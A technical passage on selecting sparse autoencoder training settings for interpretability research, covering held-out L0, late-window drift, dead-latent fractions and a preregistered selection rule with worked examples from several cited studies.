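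Using the same tokens at every checkpoint removes most of this noise, just as it does when comparing two arms. If $\rho$ is the correlation between document averages at the two checkpoints, the standard error for $D$ documents becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = s_D\,\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{D}}$$

With $\rho = 0.99$, this is 0.099, a tenth of its previous value. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* uses a similar approach for FVU, measuring it at each checkpoint on the first 65,536 activations of a sample.

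Fixed tokens don't remove the fluctuations that come from the weights. The variation between checkpoints within each half of the window shows how large these fluctuations are. If each half has four checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between the two halves' means has a standard error of about 0.21. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because neighbouring checkpoints tend to be similar.

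### How long the window should be

A short window can miss slow changes. One way to check is to divide the window into thirds with average L0s of $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$. If L0 is approaching its final value exponentially, each change is a constant fraction $r$ of the one before:

$$r = \frac{m_2 - m_3}{m_1 - m_2}, \qquad L_\infty = m_3 - (m_2 - m_3)\,\frac{r}{1-r}$$

Averages of 70, 67 and 65.5 give $r = 0.5$ and a final L0 of 64. Averages of 70.00, 69.80 and 69.61 give $r = 0.95$, so L0 still has about 5% to fall, even though it has changed by only 0.6% across the three averages. The second estimate is very sensitive to noise, which is a reason to use a longer window.

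Even a long window can be misleading if it comes too early in training. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a LessWrong post, describes one researcher's experience with Google DeepMind's original JumpReLU recipe. Training took about 2 billion tokens. L0 hardly fell until after the first billion, and raising the penalty coefficient seemed to have no effect before then. A run that stopped after 500 million tokens could therefore show very little drift although it was far from finished. Comparing its held-out L0 with the target would reveal the problem.

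A window that is too long may include warm-up or the initial fall in L0, and runs that settled later would then fail the drift check. The last 10% of training is a reasonable starting point if it begins after the last scheduled change to the penalty and, for a moving average with decay 0.999, covers at least 5,000 steps. The study should fix the window before training and use the same one in every arm.

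### A collapse triggered by moving thresholds

The collapse mentioned earlier, in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, shows what can happen when thresholds start to move. Each latent in this design has a positive and a negative threshold, so it can represent opposite concepts with one direction. The thresholds stayed at their initial values for the first 80,000 of 450,000 training steps. In the residual stream halfway through SmolLM3-3B, 17 of the 24 full-width runs in the main experiment collapsed, typically starting eight steps after the thresholds began to move.

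The authors then trained 12 more full-width runs to test possible causes, and all of them collapsed. Neither changing how long the thresholds stayed fixed (0, 40,000 or 80,000 steps) nor reducing the auxiliary loss weight from 1.0 to 0.3 prevented the collapse.

The runs differed in whether resampling a dead latent also reset its thresholds to their initial values. The counts below exclude the 12 additional runs.

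| Thresholds reset? | Latents | Initial threshold | Collapsed | Degraded | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 32,768 | 0.1 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| No | 32,768 | 0.3 | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| No | 32,768 | 0.5 | 17 | 0 | 7 |
| No | 32,768 | 1.0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 16,384 | 0.001 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| No | 16,384 | 1.0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | 32,768 | 0.001 or 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Yes | 16,384 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

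The paper recommends a small initial threshold together with resets. The evidence for resets is strong at this site, although the full-width runs with resets lasted only 200,000 or 225,000 steps. The other five sites were stable without resets.

It is less clear how resets help. While the thresholds are frozen at their initial values, resetting them should have no effect. They are released at step 80,000, and the next resampling comes at step 87,500, long after the typical collapse has begun. Resets may therefore help runs recover from an early disturbance rather than prevent it.

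The authors counted a run as collapsed if its final $R^2$ was below 0.5, or if its loss was more than ten times an early baseline on over 10% of later steps. This rule depends on reconstruction, so a study that selects settings without looking at reconstruction can't use it as it stands. L0 would be a poor substitute, because two seeds at one penalty coefficient had L0s of 48.3 and 48.9 but $R^2$ values of 0.94 and −0.46. The typical collapse also began about 370,000 steps before the end of training, so L0 could have settled again before a late window started.

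### When the learning rate stops the drift

Lowering the learning rate to zero stops drift whether or not the SAE has reached a good solution. According to Stevens, Anthropic lowers it linearly to zero over the last 20% of training, while OpenAI didn't lower it at all. He himself uses a cosine schedule that falls to zero over the whole run after warm-up. These schedules leave very different amounts of movement in a window covering the last 10% of training:

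| Schedule | Average learning rate in the window, relative to its peak |
|---|---|
| Constant | 100% |
| Linear decay over the final third | 15% |
| Linear decay over the final 20% | 25% |
| Cosine decay over the whole run | 0.8% |

Suppose the median threshold changes by 0.2% in this window under the cosine schedule. If steps are proportional to the learning rate and all go in the same direction, the change at the peak rate would have been about 24%. A fixed limit on drift would therefore favour settings whose learning rate decays faster, and so would comparing drift between arms with different schedules.

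Researchers can measure drift before the decay begins, or continue a copy of the run from that point at the full learning rate. They can also check gradients, which don't shrink just because the learning rate does. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* records gradient norms and relative update sizes separately for the encoder and decoder. Gradients from single batches are noisy even at a good solution, so they need averaging over many batches.

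Decay is still useful because it reduces random movement of the weights. But low drift at any learning rate can't show that an SAE has found the right features. Plascencia's dictionaries stayed poor even with twice the training.

### Latents that change after the totals settle

Latents can also keep changing long after reconstruction has stopped improving. Two studies presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 examined this by comparing SAEs trained from different seeds. For two dictionaries with directions $d_i$ and $d'_j$, the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) is

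$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_j\,\cos(d_i, d'_j)$$

Unrelated dictionaries have an MMCS above zero, because the best match among many random directions always has some similarity. Studies therefore compare the measured MMCS with the value for random dictionaries.

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, with 128-dimensional activations. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20. For TopK SAEs, MMCS kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random value of about 0.30. Stopping when reconstruction settled would have produced dictionaries that were still changing substantially.

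Liu also found the delay in Pythia language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. At layer 21 of the largest, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached an MMCS 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value after enough training. The random value is about 0.11 for a few thousand latents in 1,024 dimensions, so these ratios correspond to an MMCS of roughly 0.5. Because random similarity is lower here than in the arithmetic model, the ratios don't show that these dictionaries agreed more closely.

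The second study, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that when SAEs trained on stored activations with limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoder directions was still within 1.5% of its random value. Longer training made the directions more similar, but the agreement between the latents' activations and functions lagged behind.

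*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. It reports that latents which reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, they often span the same low-dimensional subspace in every run, but each SAE divides it differently. Their directions can therefore change during training with little effect on reconstruction.

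Measuring agreement between seeds too early can make a poor setting look acceptable. In Liu's experiments, resampling dead latents raised MMCS to 0.888 by epoch 10, but MMCS later fell below that of runs without resampling. Resampling may temporarily point latents from different seeds at the same poorly reconstructed inputs.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that papers should routinely report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction. But requiring full agreement would be too strict for choosing settings, because *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

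Another check takes less compute because it needs only one run. It compares each latent's direction at the start and end of the window, then reports the median cosine similarity and the share of latents whose similarity is below a cutoff such as 0.95. This shows whether the dictionary is still changing, but checking whether another run would find the same latents requires a second seed.

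## Dead fraction: how much of the dictionary is in use?

An SAE's L0 can be on target and steady while most of its dictionary never fires. With an L0 of 64, the active latents could come from a pool of 30,000 or 500, and the dead fraction distinguishes the two cases. Chanin's audit found the dead fraction precise, but it is harder to interpret because it depends on the number of tokens counted, L0, dictionary size and the activations themselves.

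### How latents die

A latent in a TopK SAE is dead if its pre-activation is negative on every token, or if it is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* calls the first case dead-by-ReLU and the second dead-by-TopK. Either way, the latent adds nothing to the output, so the reconstruction error gives its encoder weights no gradient. It can fire again only if something else changes, such as a shared bias or the pre-activations of other latents.

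An L1 penalty can kill a latent gradually. When directions don't overlap, the penalty lowers every active entry by $\lambda/2$, which is why $\lambda = 0.6$ removed the entry 0.3 in the toy example. If 0.3 were that latent's largest entry on any input, the latent would now be dead. In JumpReLU, a latent dies if its threshold rises above every pre-activation it produces. Once all of those pre-activations fall below the window in which the threshold receives a gradient, the threshold stops moving too. A high learning rate can also kill latents that started out alive.

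### How training revives them

The auxiliary loss trains dead latents on the residual $e_b = x_b - \hat{x}_b$, the error that the active latents leave on token $b$. Let $a_b$ be a code that contains only the 256 dead latents with the largest pre-activations, with negative values set to zero. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, the loss is proportional to

$$\frac{\sum_b \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\,a_b - e_b \rVert^2}{\sum_b \lVert x_b - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

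and switches off when no latent is dead. The training code treats $e_b$ as a constant, so this loss doesn't change the encoder weights of the active latents. At most 3 of the 16,384 latents were dead at any recorded checkpoint.

In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) divide by the variance of the residual instead of that of the activations. If FVU is 0.1, the same squared error then counts ten times as much. Both papers use a weight of 1/32, but the weights aren't equivalent.

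Resampling is a more drastic method that gives dead latents new weights, usually pointing them towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Every 250 steps, *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) resamples any latent that has been inactive for at least 100 steps. A latent resampled just before training ends may fire only temporarily, so the final count of dead latents should come well after the last resampling.

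Both methods use the reconstruction error to decide what a dead latent should learn, so the dead fraction partly reflects how well the SAE learned to reduce that error. A rule that prefers fewer dead latents will tend to favour some settings that reconstruct better, and the correlation $\rho$ in the leakage formula will rarely be zero. The leakage is much weaker than when choosing by FVU itself, but a study shouldn't describe the dead fraction as independent of reconstruction.

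### How many tokens to count

A latent that fires rarely can look dead in a small sample. If it fires on a share $p$ of tokens, and tokens are independent, the probability of missing it in $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A latent that fires on average once per 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of 100,000 tokens. That chance falls to 0.005% with a million tokens and practically zero with 10 million. A 95% chance of seeing a latent fire at least once takes about $3/p$ tokens, where $p$ is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. For this latent, that is 300,000 tokens.

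Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents, all of them alive. On average, 5,000 fire once per 10,000 tokens, 3,000 fire once per 100,000, and 2,000 fire once per million. The expected dead fraction is 29% when measured on 100,000 tokens, 7% on a million, and zero on 10 million. Two papers could therefore report dead fractions of 29% and zero for the same SAE.

Published windows differ by even more. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) train with batches of 2,048 activations and treat a latent as dead after 100 steps (204,800 activations) without firing.

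| Work | Window | Use | Chance of missing a latent with $p = 1/100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and Li | 1,000 tokens | auxiliary loss | 99% |
| *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* | 100,000 samples | evaluation | 37% |
| Yin and colleagues | 204,800 activations | auxiliary loss | 13% |
| Baker and Li | 1 million tokens | evaluation | 0.005% |
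| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | 10 million activations | auxiliary loss and reported counts | almost zero |

A short window does less harm in the auxiliary loss than in an evaluation, because in the loss it only gives rare latents some extra training. But with a window of 1,000 tokens, a latent that fires once per 100,000 tokens would count as dead nearly all the time, and the auxiliary loss would keep pulling it towards the current residual.

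Real tokens aren't independent. A latent for chess openings may fire 50 times in one document and then not at all in the next thousand. If a latent fires in bursts of $b$ tokens on average, $N$ tokens contain only about $pN/b$ bursts, and the probability of missing it becomes roughly

$$e^{-pN/b}$$

If a latent fires on a fraction $p = 1/100{,}000$ of tokens, in bursts of 10, it has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ tokens. The chance would be 0.005% if it fired independently on each token. Sampling fewer tokens from each of more documents reduces this problem without increasing $N$.

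The window should also suit the size of the dictionary, because a fixed window makes larger dictionaries appear to have a larger dead fraction. The average latent fires on a fraction $L_0/M$ of tokens. With an L0 of 64 and 32,768 latents, it fires once per 512 tokens, and a latent a hundred times rarer has a 14% chance of not firing in 100,000 independent tokens. With a million latents and the same L0, a latent a hundred times rarer than average has a 94% chance of not firing in that window.

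### When the activations decide which latents live

Many latents are dead before training begins. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* trained TopK SAEs on a middle layer of language, vision, protein and genomic models, using the same architecture, dictionary size, sparsity and learning-rate sweep for each. GPT-2 had almost no dead latents, while AlphaFold3, a protein-structure model, had 72%. The rate also differed between layers of the same model. In ESM3, another protein model, it ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

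The cause is a large average activation. In the affected layers, a few dimensions have large values that hardly change from one input to the next. If $\mu$ is the mean activation and $w_i$ holds the encoder weights of latent $i$, the pre-activation at the start of training is

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on that dimension starts at −10, which the other dimensions can almost never overcome. A latent with a weight of +0.01 starts at +10 and fires on every input.

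The paper measures the problem by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. For random encoder weights, the constant terms of different latents have a spread $\gamma$ times as large as the variation within each latent. Over $N$ samples, the varying part reaches at most about $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ standard deviations above its mean, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A latent never becomes positive if its constant term is further below zero than that, which gives

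$$P(\text{never positive}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

with $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/M)$. The second formula replaces zero with the higher bar that a latent must clear to be among the top $k$. For 100,000 samples, $C$ is about 4.26. With $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, the formulas give:

| $\gamma$ | Never positive | Never in the top 64 |
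|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| very large | 50% | 99.2% |

AlphaFold3, with a $\gamma$ of about 15, started with 98% of latents dead. ESM3 started with 83% dead, fewer than its $\gamma$ of about 8 would suggest. According to the paper, real activations can have more extreme values than a normal distribution, and these occasionally activate latents that the formula counts as dead. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 when counting latents that were never positive and 0.89 when counting those that never reached the top $k$.

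Most of these latents stay dead even with a much longer count. At a $\gamma$ of 8, increasing the count from 100,000 samples to 10 million raises $C$ only from 4.26 to 5.20, and the share of latents that are never positive falls from 30% to 26%. Counting over both a short and a long window therefore helps tell rare latents from dead ones. If the dead fraction is much lower in the longer window, many of the latents that seemed dead were only rare.

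### Why the auxiliary loss is not enough

Training can revive these latents, but slowly. In experiments with synthetic activations and a $\gamma$ of 20, latents that had been losing out to others revived within about 200,000 steps, as the active latents reduced their activations. Latents with permanently negative pre-activations could recover only when the SAE's bias learned the mean and subtracted it. The bias got about 90% of the way to the mean in 2 million steps. With the bias frozen, those latents never recovered. At a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

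The auxiliary loss doesn't revive dead latents, because it sets negative pre-activations to zero before decoding and so gives these latents no gradient. But it does prevent many new deaths, which occur when active latents reduce their activations and some fall below zero. At a very high $\gamma$, most of the latents were already dead at the start, so preventing new deaths helped little.

The remedy is to use an SAE that subtracts a bias from the activations before encoding, and to start that bias at the centre of the activations. The paper normally uses the geometric median as the centre because it is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean. At layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with the auxiliary loss, and almost none with centring. The centred SAEs also had better dictionaries. One with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological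 concepts, while an uncentred SAE with 8,192 latents captured 73.

Centring failed in one model, the DNA model Evo1, where about 58% of latents were still dead after training. Only 4 of Evo1's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, so only latents aligned with those directions can reach the top $k$. Whitening reduced the dead fraction to zero.

A study that compares layers or models should first measure $\gamma$, which can be done without an SAE or a reconstruction score. Otherwise, a limit on the dead fraction may reject every setting for one layer or model because of its mean activation. Centring also keeps the dead fraction low across learning rates, where it would otherwise vary widely, so the dead fraction becomes less useful for choosing a learning rate.

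Lowering the dead fraction does not always improve the dictionary. Normalising each ESM3 activation with LayerNorm cut dead latents to about 20%, but the resulting SAE captured fewer biological concepts than the ordinary SAE, in which 75% of latents were dead.

### Deaths from overlapping directions

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* proposes another cause of dead latents. When directions in the dictionary overlap strongly, a tiny shift in the activation can completely change which latents give the best sparse code under an L1 penalty. An SAE's single-layer encoder can't reproduce such abrupt changes, so some latents end up with negative pre-activations and stop learning. The paper's remedy combines a squared penalty, which makes the best code change more smoothly, with an L1 penalty that is weaker for frequently used latents.

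The paper tested this on synthetic data with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, 16 of them present at a time. All the methods worked reasonably well when the features were unrelated. But when the features shared a strong common direction, over 95% of TopK latents were dead at typical sparsity levels, compared with about 41% for the proposed method. None of the SAEs used an auxiliary loss or resampling, so the comparison doesn't show how TopK performs with its usual protection against dead latents.

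A large mean may also explain part of this result. If all features were positive and equally strong, the common direction would give the activations a $\gamma$ of about 12, and the outlier formula would predict that 96% of latents start out dead with $k = 16$. Centring the activations would be a simple way to tell the two explanations apart.

### Why L0 and width have to match

An SAE can have few dead latents simply because too many of them fire. Young trains SAEs on the memory of recurrent language models, a matrix that the models update at every token. Each latent represents a simple matrix instead of a vector. With 2,048 latents, a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 32 had 1,732 dead latents, while a JumpReLU SAE had only 16. But the JumpReLU SAE had an L0 of about 1,142, so more than half of its latents were active at once. Choosing settings only by the number of dead latents would favor the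 JumpReLU SAE, even though its codes are hardly sparse.

A higher L0 can also increase the dead fraction. Yin and colleagues evaluated public TopK SAEs for a layer of Pythia-160m:

| L0 | Alive, 4,096 latents | Squared error × 100 | Alive, 65,536 latents | Squared error × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.8% | 3.11 | 90.3% | 2.35 |
| 40 | 99.9% | 2.50 | 87.6% | 1.82 |
| 80 | 100.0% | 1.91 | 79.6% | 1.41 |
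| 160 | 99.5% | 1.30 | 66.1% | 0.99 |
| 320 | 66.3% | 0.54 | 25.5% | 0.51 |
| 640 | 23.3% | 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.16 |

In the smaller dictionary, the share of live latents falls from 99.8% to 23.3% while the error falls by 95%. At an L0 of 640, about 950 of its latents are alive, so the average live latent fires on two thirds of all tokens. The larger dictionary is 16 times as big but has only about 1,700 live latents. The activations have 768 entries, and several hundred latents active together can reconstruct them well without the rest of the dictionary.

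The effect of L0 on the dead fraction depends on the model. In Gemma-2-2b, whose activations have three times as many entries, 97.3% of 4,096 latents were still alive at an L0 of 640. A study therefore can't use one general formula to correct the dead fraction for a difference in L0, though it might for FVU.

Width matters too, because the dead fraction doesn't show how many latents are live. At an L0 of 160, the larger Pythia dictionary has about 43,300 live latents and the smaller one about 4,080. The larger one also reconstructs better, but it would fail a limit of 10% dead latents, while the smaller one would pass. Dead fractions are comparable only between SAEs with the same L0 and number of latents, and only when measured over the same tokens.

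A lower dead fraction does not necessarily mean much better reconstruction. Yin and colleagues replaced the activation function in public SAEs with a trainable one, then fine-tuned them with an auxiliary loss. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 320, the share of live latents rose from 46.3% to 99.9%, but reconstruction error fell only from 0.52 to 0.50. In Young's experiments with 2,048 latents and an L0 of 32, SAEs with matrix-shaped latents and a matching encoder had 32% dead latents on average, compared with 80% for ordinary SAEs. The ordinary SAEs still reconstructed better at all three layers tested, because their latents could take any shape.

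### Near-dead and always-on latents

A latent counts as alive if it fires even once in a million tokens. Baker and Li show how many rarely active latents can pass this test. They trained TopK SAEs with $M = 2{,}048$ latents and $k = 256$ on a one-layer language model, then measured how often each latent fired over a million tokens. If all latents fired equally often, each would be active on $k/M = 12.5\%$ of tokens. They call a latent near-dead if it fires on less than a tenth of that, or 1.25% of tokens.

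By the usual count, 99.3% of the latents were alive, but 75.4% were near-dead. The 1,544 near-dead latents can make up at most 19 of the 256 latents active on an average token. The other 504 must make up the rest, so on average each of them fires on at least 47% of tokens.

Baker and Li repeat the count with a threshold of half the uniform rate and accept a difference between SAEs only if both thresholds agree on its direction. This guards against mistaking a change in the shape of the distribution for a general improvement. When they added a penalty on the squared size of the activations, almost no latents were below a tenth of the uniform rate, but 18.4% were below half of it. The dictionary was used more evenly, but reconstruction got worse, with explained variance falling from 0.900 to 0.846.

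The term "near-dead" is somewhat misleading, because a latent for a rare feature should fire rarely. In an SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64, a tenth of the uniform rate is about once per 5,000 tokens. A latent that responded only to chess openings would fire much less often than that and could still be correct. The share of near-dead latents is more useful for comparing SAEs trained on the same activations than as a limit every SAE should meet.

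At the other extreme, some latents fire on nearly every token. When the mean activation is large, latents whose weights point along it do this from the start of training. They count as alive, but you can learn almost nothing about a token from whether they fire. In a TopK SAE, each one takes up one of the $k$ places, so an SAE with $k = 64$ and 10 such latents has 54 places left to represent what differs between tokens.

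A histogram of firing rates shows all these cases and takes no more computation than the dead fraction, since both come from the same counts. If a paper has room for only one extra number, the share of latents that fire on more than half of all tokens is a good choice. Young's JumpReLU SAE has 16 dead latents, and its average live latent fires 56% of the time. The extra number would reveal this frequent firing, which the dead count doesn't measure.

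## Combining the three diagnostics into one selection rule

Researchers already use each of the three diagnostics to judge SAEs, but no published study seems to combine them in one stated rule. Delisle and Tan tuned the sparsity penalties of two designs towards an L0 of 64 and ended with averages between 46 and 74, depending on the model. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* omits a run from one of its plots if the share of live latents never reaches 90%. Luo and colleagues checked that their measure of sparsity had levelled off. The rule described here combines these practices and adds one from preregistered studies, in which researchers settle the procedure before seeing any results.

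### The rule step by step

1. Write down the candidate settings for each arm, the target L0, the tolerances, the order of the tie-breaks and the number of new seeds. Publish this plan with a date.
2. Train every candidate and record its held-out L0, late-window drift and dead fraction. Leave FVU and spliced loss unopened.
3. Drop every candidate whose held-out L0 misses the target by more than the tolerance.
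4. Drop every candidate whose L0 or thresholds are still drifting by more than a fixed limit.
5. Find the lowest dead fraction among the remaining candidates, and keep every candidate within a small margin of it.
6. If several are left, take the one with L0 closest to the target, then the one with the least L0 drift, then the one listed first in the plan.
7. Retrain the chosen setting on new seeds and keep all the new runs, including any that fail.
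8. Open FVU and spliced loss. The new runs give the result, and the scores of the whole grid go in an appendix.

Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the candidates that survive steps 3 and 4, $D_j$ the dead fraction of candidate $j$, and $m$ the margin. Step 5 keeps

$$\mathcal{T} = \{\, j \in \mathcal{S} : D_j \le \min_{i \in \mathcal{S}} D_i + m \,\}$$

Measuring the margin from the lowest value avoids the inconsistent ties that can arise when candidates are compared in pairs. Suppose three candidates have dead fractions of 3.0%, 3.4% and 3.8%, and the margin is 0.5 percentage points. In pairwise comparisons, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first doesn't tie with the third. Measuring from the lowest value includes only the first two in the tie.

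The margin should reflect how much the dead fraction varies between seeds, which can be estimated beforehand by training one setting with several seeds. If the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.42 points, so a margin of 0.5 points is reasonable.

The rule has to check L0 first because dead fractions are comparable only between SAEs with similar L0. A weighted sum of the three diagnostics would be less suitable because a low dead fraction could make up for an L0 twice as high as intended. It would also require weights that nobody has a justification for.

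The plan must also fix the sample used to count dead latents. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* uses 100,000 held-out examples and justifies this with a plot showing that the death rate levels off at about that number. Researchers can make the same plot from a trial run and use it to choose their own sample size.

Some evidence supports using the dead fraction as the main criterion once L0 is fixed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trains SAEs on data with known features and measures how well the latents detect them with F1, which is 1 for perfect detection. With a target L0 of 40, its original JumpReLU recipe had an L0 of 45.1 and 8,069 dead latents, while an improved recipe had an L0 of 40.0 and 367 dead latents. Average F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.85, and F1 for rare features rose from 0.19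 to 0.73. These figures come from one seed, and the new recipe changed several things at once, including resampling and the learning-rate schedule. They show that fewer dead latents can accompany a much better dictionary, but they don't establish that the dead fraction would rank similar candidates correctly.

The plan should specify what to do if no candidate remains after step 4. For example, it could require the researcher to interpolate between the two nearest penalty coefficients and train two more candidates in every arm. Otherwise the researcher could keep searching in one arm and not in another.

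### An invented example

The six settings below are invented and belong to one JumpReLU arm with a target L0 of 64. The plan allows L0 to miss the target by 1.7% (62.9 to 65.1). It also allows an L0 drift of 1%, a median threshold drift of 2%, and a margin of 0.5 points for the dead fraction.

| Setting | Held-out L0 | L0 drift | Threshold drift | Dead fraction | FVU (opened last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
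| 1 | 70.2 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 0.138 |
| 2 | 64.6 | 2.6% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 0.141 |
| 3 | 63.5 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 0.143 |
| 4 | 64.9 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.3% | 0.149 |
| 5 | 63.8 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 0.146 |
| 6 | 57.5 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 0.152 |

Settings 1 and 6 fall outside the L0 range, and setting 2 is still drifting. Of the remaining three, setting 5 has the lowest dead fraction, and setting 4's is within the margin of it, so the two are tied. The rule selects setting 5 because its L0 is closer to 64.

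A researcher who chose by FVU alone would have picked setting 1, but part of its advantage comes from its higher L0. If we adjust the FVUs of settings 1 and 5 to an L0 of 64, using the exponent of 0.36 estimated earlier for GPT-2, they become 0.143 and 0.146, so setting 1's lead shrinks from 0.008 to 0.003. A researcher who chose by FVU only among settings with the right L0 would have picked setting 2, though that setting might have looked different after more training.

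Setting 3 is harder to dismiss because it has the right L0, has settled, and reconstructs slightly better than setting 5 despite having fewer live latents. The rule rejects it only for its dead fraction. Rejecting it would be a mistake if the study's purpose were to find the best SAE for reconstruction.

### When two settings miss the target equally

Delisle and Tan provide a real case in which the choice of setting decides the finding. They asked whether the 50 most important latents in one SAE reappear in SAEs trained from other seeds. One of the designs they compared was the Gated SAE, which decides whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. On Pythia-6.9B, they tried two values for the coefficient of the penalty on the gate:

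| | Coefficient 7 | Coefficient 8 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 for each of three seeds | 71.4, 70.0, 69.3 | 55.0, 58.7, 59.5 |
| Average L0 | 70.2 | 57.7 |
| Sharing among the top 50 latents | 15% | 77% |
| Sharing across the dictionary | 60.9% | 56.1% |
| FVU outside the dominant direction | 0.3191 | 0.3255 |

The TopK SAEs on the same model had an L0 of 64.0 and shared 10% of their top 50 latents, while ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared 97%. The Gated SAE resembles TopK when its coefficient is 7, because its most important latents are much less reproducible than its latents in general. Raising the coefficient to 8 makes the most important latents the more reproducible ones, which is more like the ReLU SAEs. Delisle and Tan report the 15% in their main table and note that the result is sensitive to how they calibrated sparsity.

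Choosing the setting with L0 closest to 64 doesn't solve the problem, because coefficients 7 and 8 are almost equally far from it. L0 is 6.2 latents too high with coefficient 7 and 6.3 too low with coefficient 8. The difference between these distances is less than 0.1, with a standard error of about 1.5 from variation between seeds. Coefficient 7 is closer to 64 in one seed, and coefficient 8 is closer in the other two.

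We can't choose between coefficients 7 and 8 from FVU either. Coefficient 7 has the lower FVU, but it also has more active latents. If we adjust both to an L0 of 64, coefficient 8 has the lower FVU, whether the exponent is 0.13 or 0.36.

The rule would reject both settings, since each misses the target L0 by almost 10%. Interpolation on logarithmic axes suggests a coefficient of about 7.5 for the next run. Between the two settings, sharing changes by 62 percentage points over 12.5 latents, or about 5 points per latent if the change is steady. Even an L0 within the 1.7% tolerance would therefore leave sharing uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, and by more if the change is abrupt. The tolerance has to suit the outcome that responds most strongly to L0, which isn't always FVU. Because sharing is this sensitive, it would be better to plot it against L0 than to report it at a single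 setting.

Delisle and Tan repeated part of their comparison with more closely matched L0s and five seeds per setting. The L1 SAEs now had 58 to 63 active latents, instead of 49 to 74. Their sharing remained between 95% and 99% across the eight models, so a mismatch in L0 doesn't explain why the L1 design is more reproducible. The repeat covered TopK, BatchTopK and the L1 design but not Gated SAEs, so it can't be used to choose between the 15% and 77% figures.

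### Thresholds that may not have settled

The same study also trained JumpReLU SAEs in two ways. In most of its experiments, the thresholds start from values based on the data and a schedule recalibrates them periodically. As a control, Delisle and Tan let the SAE learn its thresholds during training, with the same training budget. On GPT-2, the results were:

| Thresholds | L0 | FVU outside the dominant direction |
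|---|---|---|
| Learned | 57.0 | 0.1634 |
| Learned, dominant direction removed before training | 68.4 | 0.1197 |
| Scheduled | 65.2 | 0.1401 |

Removing the dominant direction appears to lower FVU by 27% when thresholds are learned, but the resulting SAEs also use 20% more latents. After adjusting both sets of SAEs to an L0 of 64 with an exponent of 0.36, the improvement is still about 22%. This is surprisingly large, given that removing the direction improved TopK SAEs on GPT-2 by only 2.2%.

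One possible explanation is that the ordinary learned-threshold SAEs hadn't finished training. They saw about 82 million activations, while *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that the original JumpReLU design needed around 2 billion tokens to train. Their L0 also varied more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.4 compared with 0.13 for the SAEs with scheduled thresholds. Measuring late-window drift would help test this explanation, and training for longer would test it directly.

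With a tolerance of 1.7%, the rule would reject all three rows for missing the target, even the scheduled SAEs, which are 1.9% too high. Researchers have to set the tolerance before seeing the results, because someone who liked the scheduled SAEs could easily decide afterwards that 2% was close enough.

### Other rules fixed in advance

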